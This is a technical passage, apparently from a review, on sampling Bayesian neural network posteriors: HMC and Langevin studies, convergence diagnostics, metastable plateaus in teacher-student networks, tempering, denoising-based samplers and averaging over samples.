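### Gradient methods and the share of each neuron

Most networks learn by gradient descent rather than sampling, and the limits of gradient descent are clearest for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space. A single-index target, such as a single neuron, depends on one direction, and a multi-index target depends on a fixed number of them. For multi-index targets, Troiani and co-authors (2025) determined how many examples per input dimension first-order methods, which include gradient descent on the full data set, need before they begin to align with the relevant directions. Some directions can be learned at any positive ratio of examples to dimensions, and others only above a threshold. A few, such as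 those in parity-like functions, cannot be learned at any finite ratio.

These results assume that the number of directions stays fixed as d grows, so each direction explains a fixed share of the labels. In the wide network, each of the k neurons explains a share of about 1/k. A calculation for the first gradient step shows the effect. Take the cubic activation He₃/√6 with equal readouts, a noise level of 0.1 and one student neuron in a random direction, and adjust it to increase its correlation with the labels. If its overlap with a certain teacher neuron is q, the gradient towards that neuron is 3q²/√k on average. Its random error is about √(3.3/n), and the same error is present in every other direction. With a typical q² of 1/d and n = αd², the ratio of signal to error is

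1.65·√(α/k)

For a single teacher neuron and α = 1, the signal exceeds the error. With 75 neurons, the ratio of signal to error is 0.19. But the student can match any teacher neuron, and the best match among 75 typically has a q² about 7 times larger, which raises the ratio to about 1.3. At d = 15,000 and k = 7,500, the same estimate gives about 0.3, and the ratio keeps falling as d grows. This agrees with the simulations, in which small networks escape the plateau quickly and larger ones take much longer.

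The estimate covers one step from a random start. Later steps reuse the same data and fit the residual left by the other student neurons, so a one-step estimate cannot rule out that a longer run succeeds.

The hardness that Barbier and colleagues propose for width proportional to d remains a conjecture. One way to prove it for local samplers would be to use the bottleneck argument that works for the tensor model. This requires an upper bound, valid for typical data, on the posterior probability of the states between the two solutions, relative to that of the universal solution. The free entropy formula cannot give this bound because it is reliable only at the solutions.

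## Bayesian networks on real data: when sampling works and when it only seems to

Real photographs and film reviews come without a teacher network, so chains cannot start from the teacher's weights and the optimal error is unknown. Researchers therefore check whether each chain settles and whether independent chains agree. Sampling passes these checks for networks with up to about a million weights, but chains on the universal plateau would pass them too.

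### The 2021 HMC study

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on full-sized networks for *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They sampled ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They also sampled a language network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" (Izmailov et al., 2021) sets the length of each HMC trajectory by treating the posterior as a Gaussian as wide as the prior. In that case the simulated particle, whose position represents the network's weights, would swing back and forth like a pendulum. After a quarter of a swing, its position would depend only on its random initial momentum, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. With the paper's prior and step size for CIFAR-10, a quarter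 of a swing takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step needs the gradient over all 40,960 training images. Three chains of 290 samples took more than 60 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred. The computation ran on 512 TPUs, Google's specialised chips.

To check convergence, they used R-hat, which is the variance of a quantity over the pooled samples from all chains, divided by its average variance within a single chain. (Some versions take the square root of this ratio.) R-hat is close to 1 if all chains explore the same region, and larger if each stays in its own. For the predicted probabilities on test data, R-hat was below 1.1 in about 91 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the film reviews. R-hat was also near 1 for most of the weights, but it was very large for some, reaching the tens on CIFAR-10. The chains therefore gave similar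 distributions for most predictions but not for some of the weights.

Other observations also suggest that a single chain covers a varied set of networks. For a fixed amount of computation, two chains gave slightly better predictions than one, and a third added almost nothing. Izmailov and colleagues mapped the posterior density on the plane through three samples from the same chain, taken 50 iterations apart. The samples lay on three separate peaks in this plane, so the chain must have gone around the low-density regions between them.

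On ordinary test images, the averaged predictions of the HMC samples were much more accurate than those of a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. But on test images with artificial noise and other corruptions, the HMC networks were less robust than conventionally trained ones.

### Deep networks with a million weights

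In May 2026, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues reported a broader set of sampling experiments in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*. They sampled fully connected networks that had up to ten hidden layers, usually with 200 neurons each, on training sets of up to about a thousand examples. One task was to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10. Their main sampler was Langevin Monte Carlo, which follows Langevin dynamics in small discrete steps. They ran it for about ten million steps per network and compared many of the results with HMC.

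Independent chains agreed in networks with up to about a million weights. In one network with five hidden layers and 500 training images, two chains matched in their average test error and in the mean and spread of the prediction for each test image. Each independent sample took about 500,000 steps, so a run of ten million steps yields only about 20.

The samples also match an approximate theory that treats the network as a Gaussian process, a classical method that predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar inputs. An infinitely wide network is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian process. According to the theory, a finite fully connected network with one output uses the same measure of similarity as an infinitely wide one, multiplied by a single number that depends on the data. This number accounts for 95 to 99 per cent of the measured difference between the finite and infinitely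 wide networks.

When theory and sampler agree, the chain has reached the state that the theory describes, but in some of these networks that state was only metastable. With six or more hidden layers, 2.5 examples per neuron in a layer and a low noise level, the chains first settled at the predicted error. Later, the training and test errors dropped abruptly, and no chain returned to the first state. The drop became sharper as the networks and training sets grew, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of small size. Langevin dynamics and two related samplers took millions of steps to leave the first state, while HMC took a few hundred of its much longer updates.

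This resembles the universal plateau, since in both cases a simple theory predicts the error at which the chains stall. But here the training error falls when the chains escape, while in the teacher-student network it stays the same. The fall doesn't help someone who stops the run too early, because it comes only with the escape. There is also no theory of the lower state in the deep networks, and no informed start without a teacher, so the lower state could itself be a plateau above a better one.

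Sampling became slower with more neurons and with more examples per neuron. Baglioni and colleagues still expect sampling to be feasible for networks with 10,000 or more neurons per layer at about one example per neuron. At the limit of what they could run, the chains failed. Two chains for a network with four hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, sampled at a very low temperature, ended with different average errors after 8 million steps in 20 hours. They warn that "exponentially long timescales can be hidden behind apparently flat histories".

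### Examples per weight

The universal plateau appears in networks with several training examples per weight. The networks trained on real data had far fewer.

| Network | Training examples | Weights | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hidden layers of 200 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 500 | more than 160,000 | less than 0.004 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 40,960 | about 270,000 | 0.15 |
| Teacher-student, tanh(2x), d = 150, α = 2.5 | 56,250 | 11,250 | 5 |
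| Teacher-student, ReLU, d = 150, α = 5 | 112,500 | 11,250 | 10 |

A student needs a number of examples comparable to its number of weights to align its neurons with a teacher's. In the cubic example with Gaussian weights, the transition occurs at about 1.3 examples per weight. With much less data, the specialisation solution does not dominate the posterior, so a chain in the universal state is sampling correctly. Baglioni and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. They increase the number of examples in proportion to the width, so larger networks have fewer examples per weight, while specialisation needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the width.

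*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) compares different amounts of data in a single model, using hybrid Monte Carlo (the original name of HMC). The model is a tree committee machine, a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron receives its own block of the inputs. The labels were random, so the network could only memorise them. With few examples per weight, the weights that fit the data form a large flat region, which the sampler explores easily. Near the interpolation threshold, where the network can barely fit all the labels, the region becomes spiky, and samplers at low temperature get trapped in the spikes. Gradient descent benefits from the same spikes, because it only has to find one of them.

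Low-loss paths connect the spikes. Zambon and colleagues started two copies of the network at different solutions and ran HMC on both, adding a penalty whenever the distance between the copies exceeded the smallest distance reached so far. The copies met without leaving the low-loss region, though the paths between them were complicated. An ordinary chain has no penalty to stop it from drifting back, so it can fail to find such a path.

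This experiment supports the explanation that the data cause the difficulty, because the difficulty changed with the amount of data while the model and the sampler stayed the same. The trapping has a different cause than in the teacher-student network, since with random labels there is no teacher for the student to align with.

Yet a low number of examples per weight does not guarantee easy sampling. Sampling stalled in the deep networks with six or more hidden layers, even though they had only about 0.002 examples per weight. Real images also have far more structure than random Gaussian inputs, and counting weights may overstate how much a network has to learn before some of its neurons align with useful features. Nobody has worked out whether a specialisation transition exists for real images, or where it would lie.

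How much a sampling failure raises the error also depends on the target. In the simulations, the teacher is as wide as the student, and failing to align with its neurons can triple the error. Labels such as "car" and "plane" may not come from anything like a wide random network. If a smooth function of the pixels already predicts them as well as the data allow, a sampler that fails to align individual neurons loses no accuracy.

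Chains can also agree on predictions more easily than on weights. With 500 training examples, the network's fit to the data depends on 500 outputs, however many weights it has. Baglioni and colleagues give this as part of the reason their chains agree. A chain can accurately represent the distribution of these outputs after visiting only a tiny part of weight space.

### Sampling with small batches

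Exact HMC requires a lot of computation on large data sets because it uses full-data gradients. Computing each trajectory on a small batch and then testing the end point on the full data is correct in principle. But the trajectory then follows the energy landscape of the batch instead of the full data, and the test rejects nearly all proposals unless the trajectories are very short.

*Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) uses the error in the batch gradient as part of the noise that Langevin dynamics needs. The method estimates the variance of this error for each weight and adds only the remaining noise. It also gives each weight a fictitious mass, chosen so that the batch error stays small compared with the total noise. The sampling is approximate because the method ignores correlations between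 the errors of different weights and has no acceptance test.

On a small network, the new method's statistics matched those of exact HMC. On larger networks, HMC quickly became inefficient, while the new method still worked with more than a million weights. It also moved the weights further than the other samplers in the comparison for the same amount of computation. Moving further is useful, but it is weak evidence that a chain is in the right state, since weights on the universal plateau also move constantly. The match with exact HMC on a small network shows that the approximation is accurate, but both samplers could still be stuck in the same place.

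### Kinks in ReLU networks

Inaccuracy in the simulated motion can also slow sampling, even without metastable states. The slope of the ReLU function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of the energy jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a neuron on or off for a training example. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (Dinh, Ho and Nguyen, 2024) calculates how these jumps affect HMC.

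A leapfrog step changes the momentum using the average of the gradients at the start and the end of the step. For a smooth energy this average is very accurate, and the error in the total energy H is of order ε³ for a step of size ε. Suppose instead that the particle crosses a kink, after a time ε₁ and with a time ε₂ left in the step. To leading order, the error is then

ΔH = ½(ε₂ − ε₁) p·(g₊ − g₋)

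where p is the momentum and g₋ and g₊ are the gradients just before and just after the kink. The average treats the step as if the crossing happened exactly halfway, and only then does the error cancel. Otherwise it is of order ε. Halving the step size makes the error of a smooth step eight times smaller, but it only halves the error at a kink.

Larger errors cause more rejections. Dinh and colleagues prove that the sampler still has the correct long-run distribution, but it needs smaller steps. For an idealised target with D independent weights, the step size must shrink as D^(−1/2), compared with D^(−1/4) for smooth energies. They also find that the best acceptance rate is about 0.45, lower than the 0.65 usually recommended for HMC. If constant factors are similar, a trajectory for the 11,250 weights of the teacher-student example takes about ten times as many steps as it would with a smooth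 activation.

ReLU's kinks slow sampling, but much less than a barrier does. Doubling the input dimension d quadruples the number of weights, which multiplies the extra computation due to the kinks by about 1.4. The same doubling squares an escape time that grows exponentially in d. The kinks also cannot explain the universal plateau, because it appears with tanh, which is smooth. Izmailov and colleagues avoided the kinks by replacing ReLU with Swish, a smooth activation, which improved their acceptance rates without hurting performance.

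### Neurons in a different order

Two chains can also end up at different weights for a harmless reason. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their readout weights, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. With 75 neurons, every setting of the weights has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁹ copies that differ only in the order of the neurons. No chain will visit them all, but that doesn't matter because they all give the same predictions.

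R-hat for the weights can be misleading because reordering the hidden neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. In the specialised state of the tanh network, where the overlap is about 0.93, two chains can line up with the teacher's neurons in different orders. Each weight then has a variance of about 1 in the pooled samples, as under the prior, but only about 1 − 0.93 = 0.07 within one chain. R-hat, taken as the ratio of these variances, is about 14, although both chains are sampling correctly.

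On the universal plateau, by contrast, two samples should have no overlap according to the theory. The weights of a chain that explores this state therefore eventually become uncorrelated with their starting values, and R-hat for the weights falls towards 1. R-hat would then indicate convergence in the state with the higher error but not in the better one.

One can avoid the problem by matching the neurons of the two chains before comparing them, or by comparing only quantities that do not depend on neuron order, such as predictions. The tree committee machine does not have this symmetry because its neurons receive different inputs, which is one reason Zambon and colleagues chose it.

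### What the diagnostics can miss

Each diagnostic can detect certain failures, but none can prove that a chain has converged. The table shows the result each would give for a chain stuck on the universal plateau of a teacher-student network.

| Diagnostic | What it checks | Verdict on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Trace plot | whether the error has stopped drifting | passes |
| Blocking | whether the run contains many independent samples | passes |
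| R-hat for predictions | whether chains from different random starts agree | passes |
| R-hat for weights | the same, weight by weight | passes once the chains forget their weights |
| Comparison with an informed start, using the training error | whether the chain agrees with one that started at the teacher | passes |
| Comparison with an informed start, using the test error | the same | fails, as it should |

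A trace plot shows some quantity, usually the error, at each step of the run. It reveals when a chain is still improving, but a flat curve only shows that the quantity has not changed so far. If escapes occur at a constant rate and take 490 million steps on average, as in the earlier illustration with d = 400, a run of ten million steps has a 98 per cent chance of not reaching the better state.

Comparing several chains gives only limited protection. In the same example, ten chains of ten million steps would all still be on the plateau in about 81 per cent of cases, and R-hat would be close to 1. R-hat is good at detecting chains stuck in different traps, but here they are all stuck in the same one.

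Blocking estimates how much independent information a run contains. One divides the history into blocks, averages each block, and computes the statistical error from the block averages. Neighbouring short blocks are correlated, so they give too small an error, and the estimate rises with block length until the blocks are independent. In the 2,500-neuron run, the estimate never levelled off, which correctly showed that the chain was too short. In a metastable run with seven hidden layers, it levelled off both before and after the drop, and Baglioni and colleagues observe that the chain looked equilibrated in both states.

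Other checks use quantities whose posterior average is known exactly. For continuous weights, for example, the average of a weight times the derivative of the negative log-posterior with respect to that weight is always 1. A wrong gradient or too large a step size breaks this identity. But a chain that is in equilibrium within a metastable state satisfies it almost perfectly, because the only deviation comes from the edges of the region, which the chain rarely visits. The Nishimori test also can't detect that such a chain is trapped.

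### Synthetic labels for real inputs

The comparison with an informed start is the only check in the table that can detect the plateau. It requires labels from a teacher network but works with any inputs. One can draw a network from the prior, replace the labels of a real data set with that network's noisy outputs, and run the sampler from both starts.

If the two chains disagree, the sampler cannot be trusted at that size. If they agree, it has passed a stricter test than R-hat. The result applies to the real labels only by analogy, because a random teacher may be easier or harder to learn than the true rule, and a barrier may exist for one but not the other.

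The choice of quantity to compare also matters. Piccioli and colleagues define convergence using all quantities that barely fluctuate in large systems, but some converge much earlier than others. In the teacher-student network, a stuck chain already has the right training error, so the comparison has to use the test error or the overlap with the teacher.

They use this test to evaluate their own sampler, which works on a modified model. In the usual model, noise enters only at the label. They add a little Gaussian noise to the input and output of every neuron and treat these noisy values as unknowns alongside the weights. Each group of unknowns then has a simple distribution when the others are held fixed, so the sampler redraws the groups in turn. This is called Gibbs sampling. For a network with one hidden layer, one round looks like this.

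1. Redraw the inner weights. Given the neurons' inputs on all examples, this is an ordinary linear regression, and the weights follow a Gaussian distribution.
2. Redraw the neurons' outputs, which are also Gaussian given their inputs, the readout weights and the labels.
3. Redraw the readout weights, which is another linear regression.
4. Redraw the neurons' inputs. Each one is a separate one-dimensional problem, and Piccioli and colleagues give recipes for ReLU, sign and absolute-value activations.

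The method has no step size to tune and never rejects a move. On small networks, it performed about as well as HMC and a Langevin sampler with an acceptance test, on both real and synthetic data. It uses much more memory than either, because it stores two numbers for each pair of neuron and example. In the teacher-student network with α = 5 and d = 150, that is about 17 million numbers, compared with 11,250 inner weights.

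With this much data, the sampler moves through weight space in small steps even though it redraws all the weights at once. If the noise on the neurons' inputs has variance 0.1, the regression in step 1 determines each weight to within about 0.01, while the weights themselves are of order 1. There is therefore no reason to expect the sampler to find rare regions faster than HMC does.

### A disputed result

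The chains in the 2021 HMC study mixed better in predictions than in weights, which led to a public dispute about the study. Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, argues in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the chains did not cover the posterior properly. He claims that the HMC networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD, and argues that this points to a faulty sampler because Bayesian averaging is the best possible use of the data. He also cites the large R-hat values for some weights. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so chains can mix well in predictions without sampling each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. He guesses that the chains jumped between many small regions that generalise poorly and spent too little time in the large ones.

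Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC clearly beat SGD on the ordinary test images and did worse only when the test images differed systematically from the training images. Bayesian averaging is guaranteed to be optimal only if the test data come from the same source as the training data and the prior and noise model are correct, and nobody knows the correct prior or noise model for photographs. The poor results on corrupted images are therefore no evidence against the sampler.

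Bushnaq is right that an R-hat near 1 for predictions does not prove that the chains sampled the posterior. But the large R-hat values for some weights are weaker evidence of poor sampling than he suggests, because a correct sampler would also produce them if its chains had settled on different orderings of the neurons. Izmailov and colleagues compared the raw weights in their R-hat analysis, so they did not separate poor sampling from differences in neuron order.

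The mechanism he proposes is also doubtful. Once HMC follows the posterior, it moves between any two regions equally often in both directions, so a chain that jumps freely spends the right share of its time in each. The proportions go wrong when jumps are rare. In the teacher-student network, where researchers can check the answer, the error is also in the opposite direction, because the chains stay in the large, easily found region and miss a small one that generalises better.

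Labelling the CIFAR-10 images with a random ResNet-20 and running HMC from both starts would test the sampler directly. The experiment would take a lot of compute, at 60 million passes through the data for three chains. The result would apply only to samplers at 0.15 examples per weight, where the teacher-student theory gives little reason to expect a specialised state.

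## Attempts to escape: tempering, other samplers and wider networks

To leave the universal plateau, a sampler must get past a free-energy barrier. Tempering and diffusion-based sampling try to lower the barrier or find a way around it. Averaging and wider networks instead reduce the sampler's error while it stays on the plateau, which is much easier.

### Changing the temperature

Tempering replaces the posterior with a family of distributions, one for each temperature T:

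P_T(W) ∝ P(W) exp(−E(W)/T)

At T = 1 the tempered distribution is the posterior, and at infinite T it is the prior. With Gaussian label noise, dividing the energy by T is equivalent to having the student assume a noise level of TΔ when the true level is Δ. Chains move more freely at high temperature because energy differences are divided by T. In the earlier ReLU example with binary weights and a noise level of 0.1, flipping one weight near the teacher raises the energy by about 100. At T = 12.5 this increase shrinks to about 8.

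Simulated annealing, which Horner studied in the perceptron, cools a single chain. Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs one copy of the network at each of many temperatures and now and then swaps the weights of two neighbouring copies. If the copies at temperatures T₁ and T₂ have energies E₁ and E₂, the swap goes through with probability

min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(E₁ − E₂)])

The exponential is the joint probability of the two copies after the swap divided by their joint probability before it, so each copy keeps sampling its own distribution exactly. The sampler always accepts a swap that gives the colder copy the lower energy. For T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 1.1, it accepts a swap about 16 per cent of the time if the colder copy's energy is already lower by 20.

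Neighbouring temperatures have to be close together for swaps to be accepted often. If the data pin down every weight in the teacher-student network with 11,250 inner weights, each weight adds T/2 to the average energy, and only about a third of swaps are accepted when neighbouring temperatures differ by 2 per cent. Covering a factor of ten in temperature then takes about 120 copies, and this number grows in proportion to d.

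Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, combined replica exchange with HMC to sample small classifiers of handwritten digits. The networks had three hidden layers of 40 neurons. To sample one of these networks, they ran copies at 112 temperatures from 0.01 to 100, about 9 per cent apart. Each copy ran 10 HMC trajectories of 100 steps between rounds of swaps.

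Sampling at T = 1 gave a lower test error than ordinary minimisation of the training error, but T = 1 was not always the best temperature. The test error was lowest near T = 1 with 50 or 500 training images, and at a higher temperature with 5,000. The best temperature also differed between the two networks tested. The suggested stopping rule for annealing is to cool until the average error on held-out images starts to rise, then go back to the weights with the lowest held-out error.

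These results concern overfitting more than trapping. If the model's assumptions are correct, as in the teacher-student test, averaging over samples works best at T = 1. A best temperature above 1 probably means that the assumptions did not suit the images, since the prior was 50 times wider than the usual range of initial weights. The stopping rule would not help on the universal plateau, because the held-out error falls to the universal value and stays there. The rule would therefore return weights from the universal solution.

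### Why cooling leads to the plateau

Tempering works only if, at some temperature, a chain can easily find the good state and then carry it down to T = 1. The theory suggests that no such temperature exists. In the rough estimate for one neuron, aligning with the teacher lowers the entropy by order dq² and improves the fit by order dq³. Raising the temperature divides the fit term by T but does not change the powers of q, so at small overlap the entropy loss exceeds the improvement in fit at any temperature.

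The free entropy formula also applies to a closely related path, in which real noise is added to the labels and the sampler uses the correct noise level, instead of only pretending that the labels are noisier. For the cubic activation with Gaussian weights, γ = 0.5 and α = 1, the specialisation solution takes over when the noise level falls below about 0.55. The equilibrium overlap then jumps from 0 to about 0.75, which makes the transition discontinuous, or first-order. A chain that cools through this point has zero overlap and can stay that way, because the valley it is in still exists when the noise reaches zero. Clean water can stay liquid below its freezing point for the same reason.

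Replica exchange has the same problem at every temperature. Swaps can pass specialised weights from one temperature to another, but some copy has to produce them first. The bound on escape times from the background section extends to all the copies together, because the chance per step that any copy reaches a ridge is at most the sum of the chances for the separate copies. With a hundred temperatures, the bound is a hundred times weaker, but the escape time is still exponential in d if the lowest ridge has a height proportional to d.

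This is only a prediction. Barbier and colleagues tested HMC, Metropolis–Hastings, GAMP-RIE and the optimiser ADAM in October, but not annealing or replica exchange.

### Annealing in a problem with a known hard phase

*Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) studies a simpler problem with known thresholds. A teacher gives each vertex of a graph one of five colours at random, then draws edges only between vertices of different colours. The student sees the edges and has to recover the colours. The average number of edges per vertex, c, corresponds to the sample ratio. The edges contain enough information to recover the colours from c = 13.23, but the best known polynomial-time method, a form of message passing, succeeds only from c = 16.

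An earlier study had concluded that simulated annealing also works everywhere above 16, but Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi found that it needs more edges than that. They explain the failure by the order in which cooling reaches two temperatures. A hot chain wanders in a large state that carries no information about the teacher's colours. At the spinodal temperature, this state becomes unstable and the chain slides towards the teacher's colouring. At the dynamical temperature, the state breaks up into exponentially many glassy valleys, and the chain gets stuck in one of them. If cooling reaches the dynamical temperature first, the chain never finds the solution. They conjecture that comparing the two temperatures gives the threshold for annealing. The glassy valleys do not affect message passing.

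Their remedy is to cool several weakly coupled copies together. In simulations, even a few copies brought the threshold very close to 16. The coupling changes the glass transition from discontinuous to continuous, and hard phases are known only in models with discontinuous transitions. They also found that the best temperature for recovering the colours is well above zero, although the true posterior corresponds to T = 0.

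The coupled copies match message passing but do not beat it, and no known polynomial-time method recovers the colours between 13.23 and 16. This suggests that coupling would be of limited use in the wide network. HMC with Gaussian weights already reaches the same error as GAMP-RIE, so coupling could at best match HMC. The binary sampler is often worse than GAMP-RIE, and coupled annealing might close that gap, in which case it would reach the universal solution.

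### Building a sample by denoising

Algorithmic stochastic localisation can draw weights from a known posterior the way a diffusion model generates an image, by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. It uses message passing in place of a trained denoiser and keeps track of a time t and a field h, with one number per weight.

1. Start with t = 0 and h = 0.
2. Tilt the posterior by multiplying it by exp(h·W − t|W|²/2), which favours weights that point along h.
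3. Run message passing to estimate the mean m of every weight under the tilted distribution.
4. Increase t by a small amount δ, and change h by δm + √δ z, where z is fresh standard Gaussian noise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tilted distribution has shrunk to a single setting of the weights. For binary weights, take the signs of the final means.

If the means are exact, the field at time t has the same distribution as tW* + √t g, where W* is an exact posterior sample and g is Gaussian noise. The field is then a noisy copy of W* that becomes clearer as t grows, and the algorithm never has to know W* in advance. No Markov chain has to cross a barrier, but step 3 is difficult because message passing has to recover W* from the data and the noisy copy.

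Whether step 3 works depends on the free entropy of this recovery problem as a function of the overlap. If the free entropy has a single maximum, message passing finds it. If there are two maxima, message passing stays at the one with the smaller overlap. The estimated means are still correct as long as that maximum is the higher one. If the maximum with the larger overlap is higher, the estimated means are wrong and the sampler fails.

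Straziota and colleagues applied this test to two kinds of perceptron with random labels. In the spherical perceptron, the weights are continuous and their squares sum to N. With a negative margin, the neuron may get examples wrong by up to a set amount, so the set of solutions is not convex. The method samples correctly throughout the replica-symmetric region, where the solutions form one connected set, and fails at the point where that set breaks into clusters. As a check, they sampled solutions with about a thousand weights at three sample ratios, and the distribution of the neuron's margins on its examples matched the theory at all three.

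For binary weights, whose typical solutions are isolated, the free entropy keeps two maxima at every time t. The higher one is at full overlap, so uniform sampling fails at every sample ratio. Replacing the strict requirement to fit every label with a smooth penalty for errors changes the target distribution and makes sampling work when there are few examples per weight. But making the penalty strong enough to enforce the labels leaves only a small part of the original distribution. Adding the strict requirement back to the smooth penalty brings back the two maxima and the failure.

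Ghio and colleagues show that diffusion, flow-based and autoregressive methods share the same problem. Flow-based methods replace the random steps of diffusion with a deterministic path, and autoregressive methods draw the weights one at a time, each conditional on those already drawn. All three need the same kind of posterior mean, computed from a noisy copy of the weights in flows and diffusion and from a partly erased copy in autoregressive methods. They therefore all fail if a discontinuous transition lies on the path from noise to sample. How they compare with Markov chains depends on the type of problem.

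- In glass models without a hidden signal, the denoising methods already fail at temperatures where Monte Carlo and Langevin dynamics still work.
- In inference problems with a hard phase, the denoising methods work as soon as message passing can solve the problem, while Markov chains need still lower noise.

The same test can be applied to the cubic two-layer network. The noisy copy changes the theory in only one place. For Gaussian weights, the relation Q = h/(1 + h) between overlap and field becomes Q = (h + t)/(1 + h + t). With γ = 0.5 and a noise level of 0.1, two competing solutions appear at some time t once α exceeds about 0.54, while the posterior itself has only the universal solution up to α ≈ 0.60. For α between these two values, HMC has no competing solution to get trapped in, but a diffusion sampler would go through a transition and fail.

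At larger α the diffusion sampler does not recover, because the universal solution never stops being a local maximum. At α = 1 it fails from the start. The solution with the smaller overlap disappears only at t ≈ 0.058, which corresponds to a copy of the teacher's weights with noise about four times as large as the weights. A copy this noisy would be enough, but the sampler has to create it itself. Before that time it follows means computed in the universal state, so it builds up a typical universal student instead. The calculation assumes that message passing for this network would follow the theory's equations.

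### Recent samplers for binary and multimodal posteriors

Other methods try to jump directly between separate peaks. *Slithering Through Gaps* (Mohanty and Zhang, 2026) proposes a four-step sampler for discrete weights.

1. Add random noise to every weight, drawn from a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.
2. Turn each noisy value back into an allowed value, with a preference for the nearest one.
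3. Accept or reject the result with a Metropolis–Hastings test.
4. Refine the weights with a gradient-based sampler for discrete variables.

A new sampler was tested on Bayesian networks with binary weights and 100 hidden tanh neurons, trained on four small regression data sets. On two of the data sets, its test error was less than 1 per cent below that of the closest competitor. On the other two, its root-mean-square test error was 0.505 and 0.462, compared with 0.863 and 0.540 for parallel tempering. On each of these two, parallel tempering and two other samplers had the same error to four decimal places, with no variation across the 50 networks in each run. Their chains appear to have frozen, and the new sampler seems to prevent this.

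Mohanty and Zhang did not test the method on a teacher-student network, and there is reason to doubt that it would find the teacher. If the first two steps flip each weight with probability p, independently of the teacher, they multiply the student's overlap with the teacher by 1 − 2p on average, so a jump moves a partly aligned student back towards zero overlap. Jumps help when a few large peaks are far apart, but not when the target is a tiny region in a huge space. The last step uses the gradient but moves locally, and Mohanty and Zhang note that the method fails if the problem within a single basin is as hard as the whole problem.

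They also argue that parallel tempering cannot connect peaks if the weight settings between them have zero probability, because zero raised to any power is still zero. This argument does not apply to the teacher-student posterior, where Gaussian label noise gives every binary weight setting a positive probability.

*Non-Equilibrium Dynamics of Hybrid Continuous-Discrete Ground-State Sampling* (Leleu and Reifenstein, 2024) combines chaotic continuous dynamics with Metropolis–Hastings steps for variables of ±1. The method ran about 100 times faster than simulated annealing on graphics processors. It was tested on systems of interacting binary variables with several equally good hidden solutions, some easier to find than others. Part of its speed comes from finding the easy solutions first, which is useful for optimisation, but a posterior sample has to give equally good solutions equal weight.

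*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) presents a method that draws samples from the posterior, estimates its normalising constant Z and scans for phase transitions. Its network experiments use five small classification data sets. Estimating Z for each solution would show which one dominates without using the replica formula, but the sampler would first have to reach both solutions, which takes exponential time.

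### Averaging over samples

One can also accept the plateau and make better use of the samples from it. Let λ⁰ be the teacher's output on a test input, and let λ̄ be the average output of s independent samples. As before, A is the average square of one output, and B is the average product of the outputs of two different networks, whether teacher or student. The average square of λ̄ contains s terms equal to A and s(s − 1) terms equal to B, all divided by s². The error is therefore

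A − 2B + [sA + s(s − 1)B]/s² = (1 + 1/s)(A − B)

Since A − B is the Bayes error, this is the factor of (s + 1)/s from the background section. On the plateau, the same formula applies with the universal error.

| Samples averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the universal error | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |

Barbier and colleagues checked the formula with HMC on a ReLU network with d = 200, α = 4 and a noise level of 0.03, and the plateau heights for averages over s samples agreed with it. Averaging can halve the error of a single sample but cannot reduce it below the universal error. In the tanh network with α = 2.5, a single specialised student has an error of about 0.06, against a universal error of 0.103, so it predicts better than any average of universal students.

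### Wider students

In the same setting, Barbier and colleagues trained students wider than the teacher. They used ADAM, a standard optimiser that follows the gradient on batches of examples and adapts the step size for each weight. The teacher had 100 hidden neurons with equal readouts, and the students had up to 500 with trainable readouts. The widest student had 100,000 inner weights, and the data set had 160,000 examples.

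A ReLU student with the teacher's width gets stuck at twice the universal error, the same as a single HMC sample. Wider students do better, and the one with 500 neurons reaches 1.2 times the universal error, as the formula predicts for an average over five samples. Barbier and colleagues explain this by treating the wide student as five networks of 100 neurons whose outputs the readouts combine. In this view, ADAM draws five independent samples from the metastable state in a single run. The errors match this explanation, but they do not show that the neurons divide into five separate groups.

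None of the wider students specialised. Each extra neuron is another chance of starting close to a teacher neuron, but this raises the best starting overlap only slightly. With 100 student neurons, the best squared overlap with a given teacher neuron at a random start is about 8/d, and with 500 it is about 11/d. The theory suggests that a student needs an overlap that does not shrink with d. The experiment used only d = 200, so it does not measure how the escape time of a wide student grows with d.

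Widening the student should also help less for tanh, because a tanh student of the teacher's width trained with ADAM already plateaus close to the universal error rather than at twice its value. An unspecialised tanh student learns only a linear function, which an optimiser can fit about as well as a Bayesian average does.

*Position* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in sampling network posteriors is exploration, not the quality of the samplers, and recommends running many parallel chains from networks trained by an optimiser. In the teacher-student network, these chains would start on the plateau, because ADAM stops there too. Parallel chains shorten the wait for the first escape. In the earlier illustration with an escape time of 490 million steps at d = 400, the first of 1,000 chains would escape after about 490,000 steps, and its lower error on held-out data would distinguish it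 from the rest. But doubling d squares the escape time, so 1,000 chains make up for only a modest increase in d.

### Readouts of different strengths

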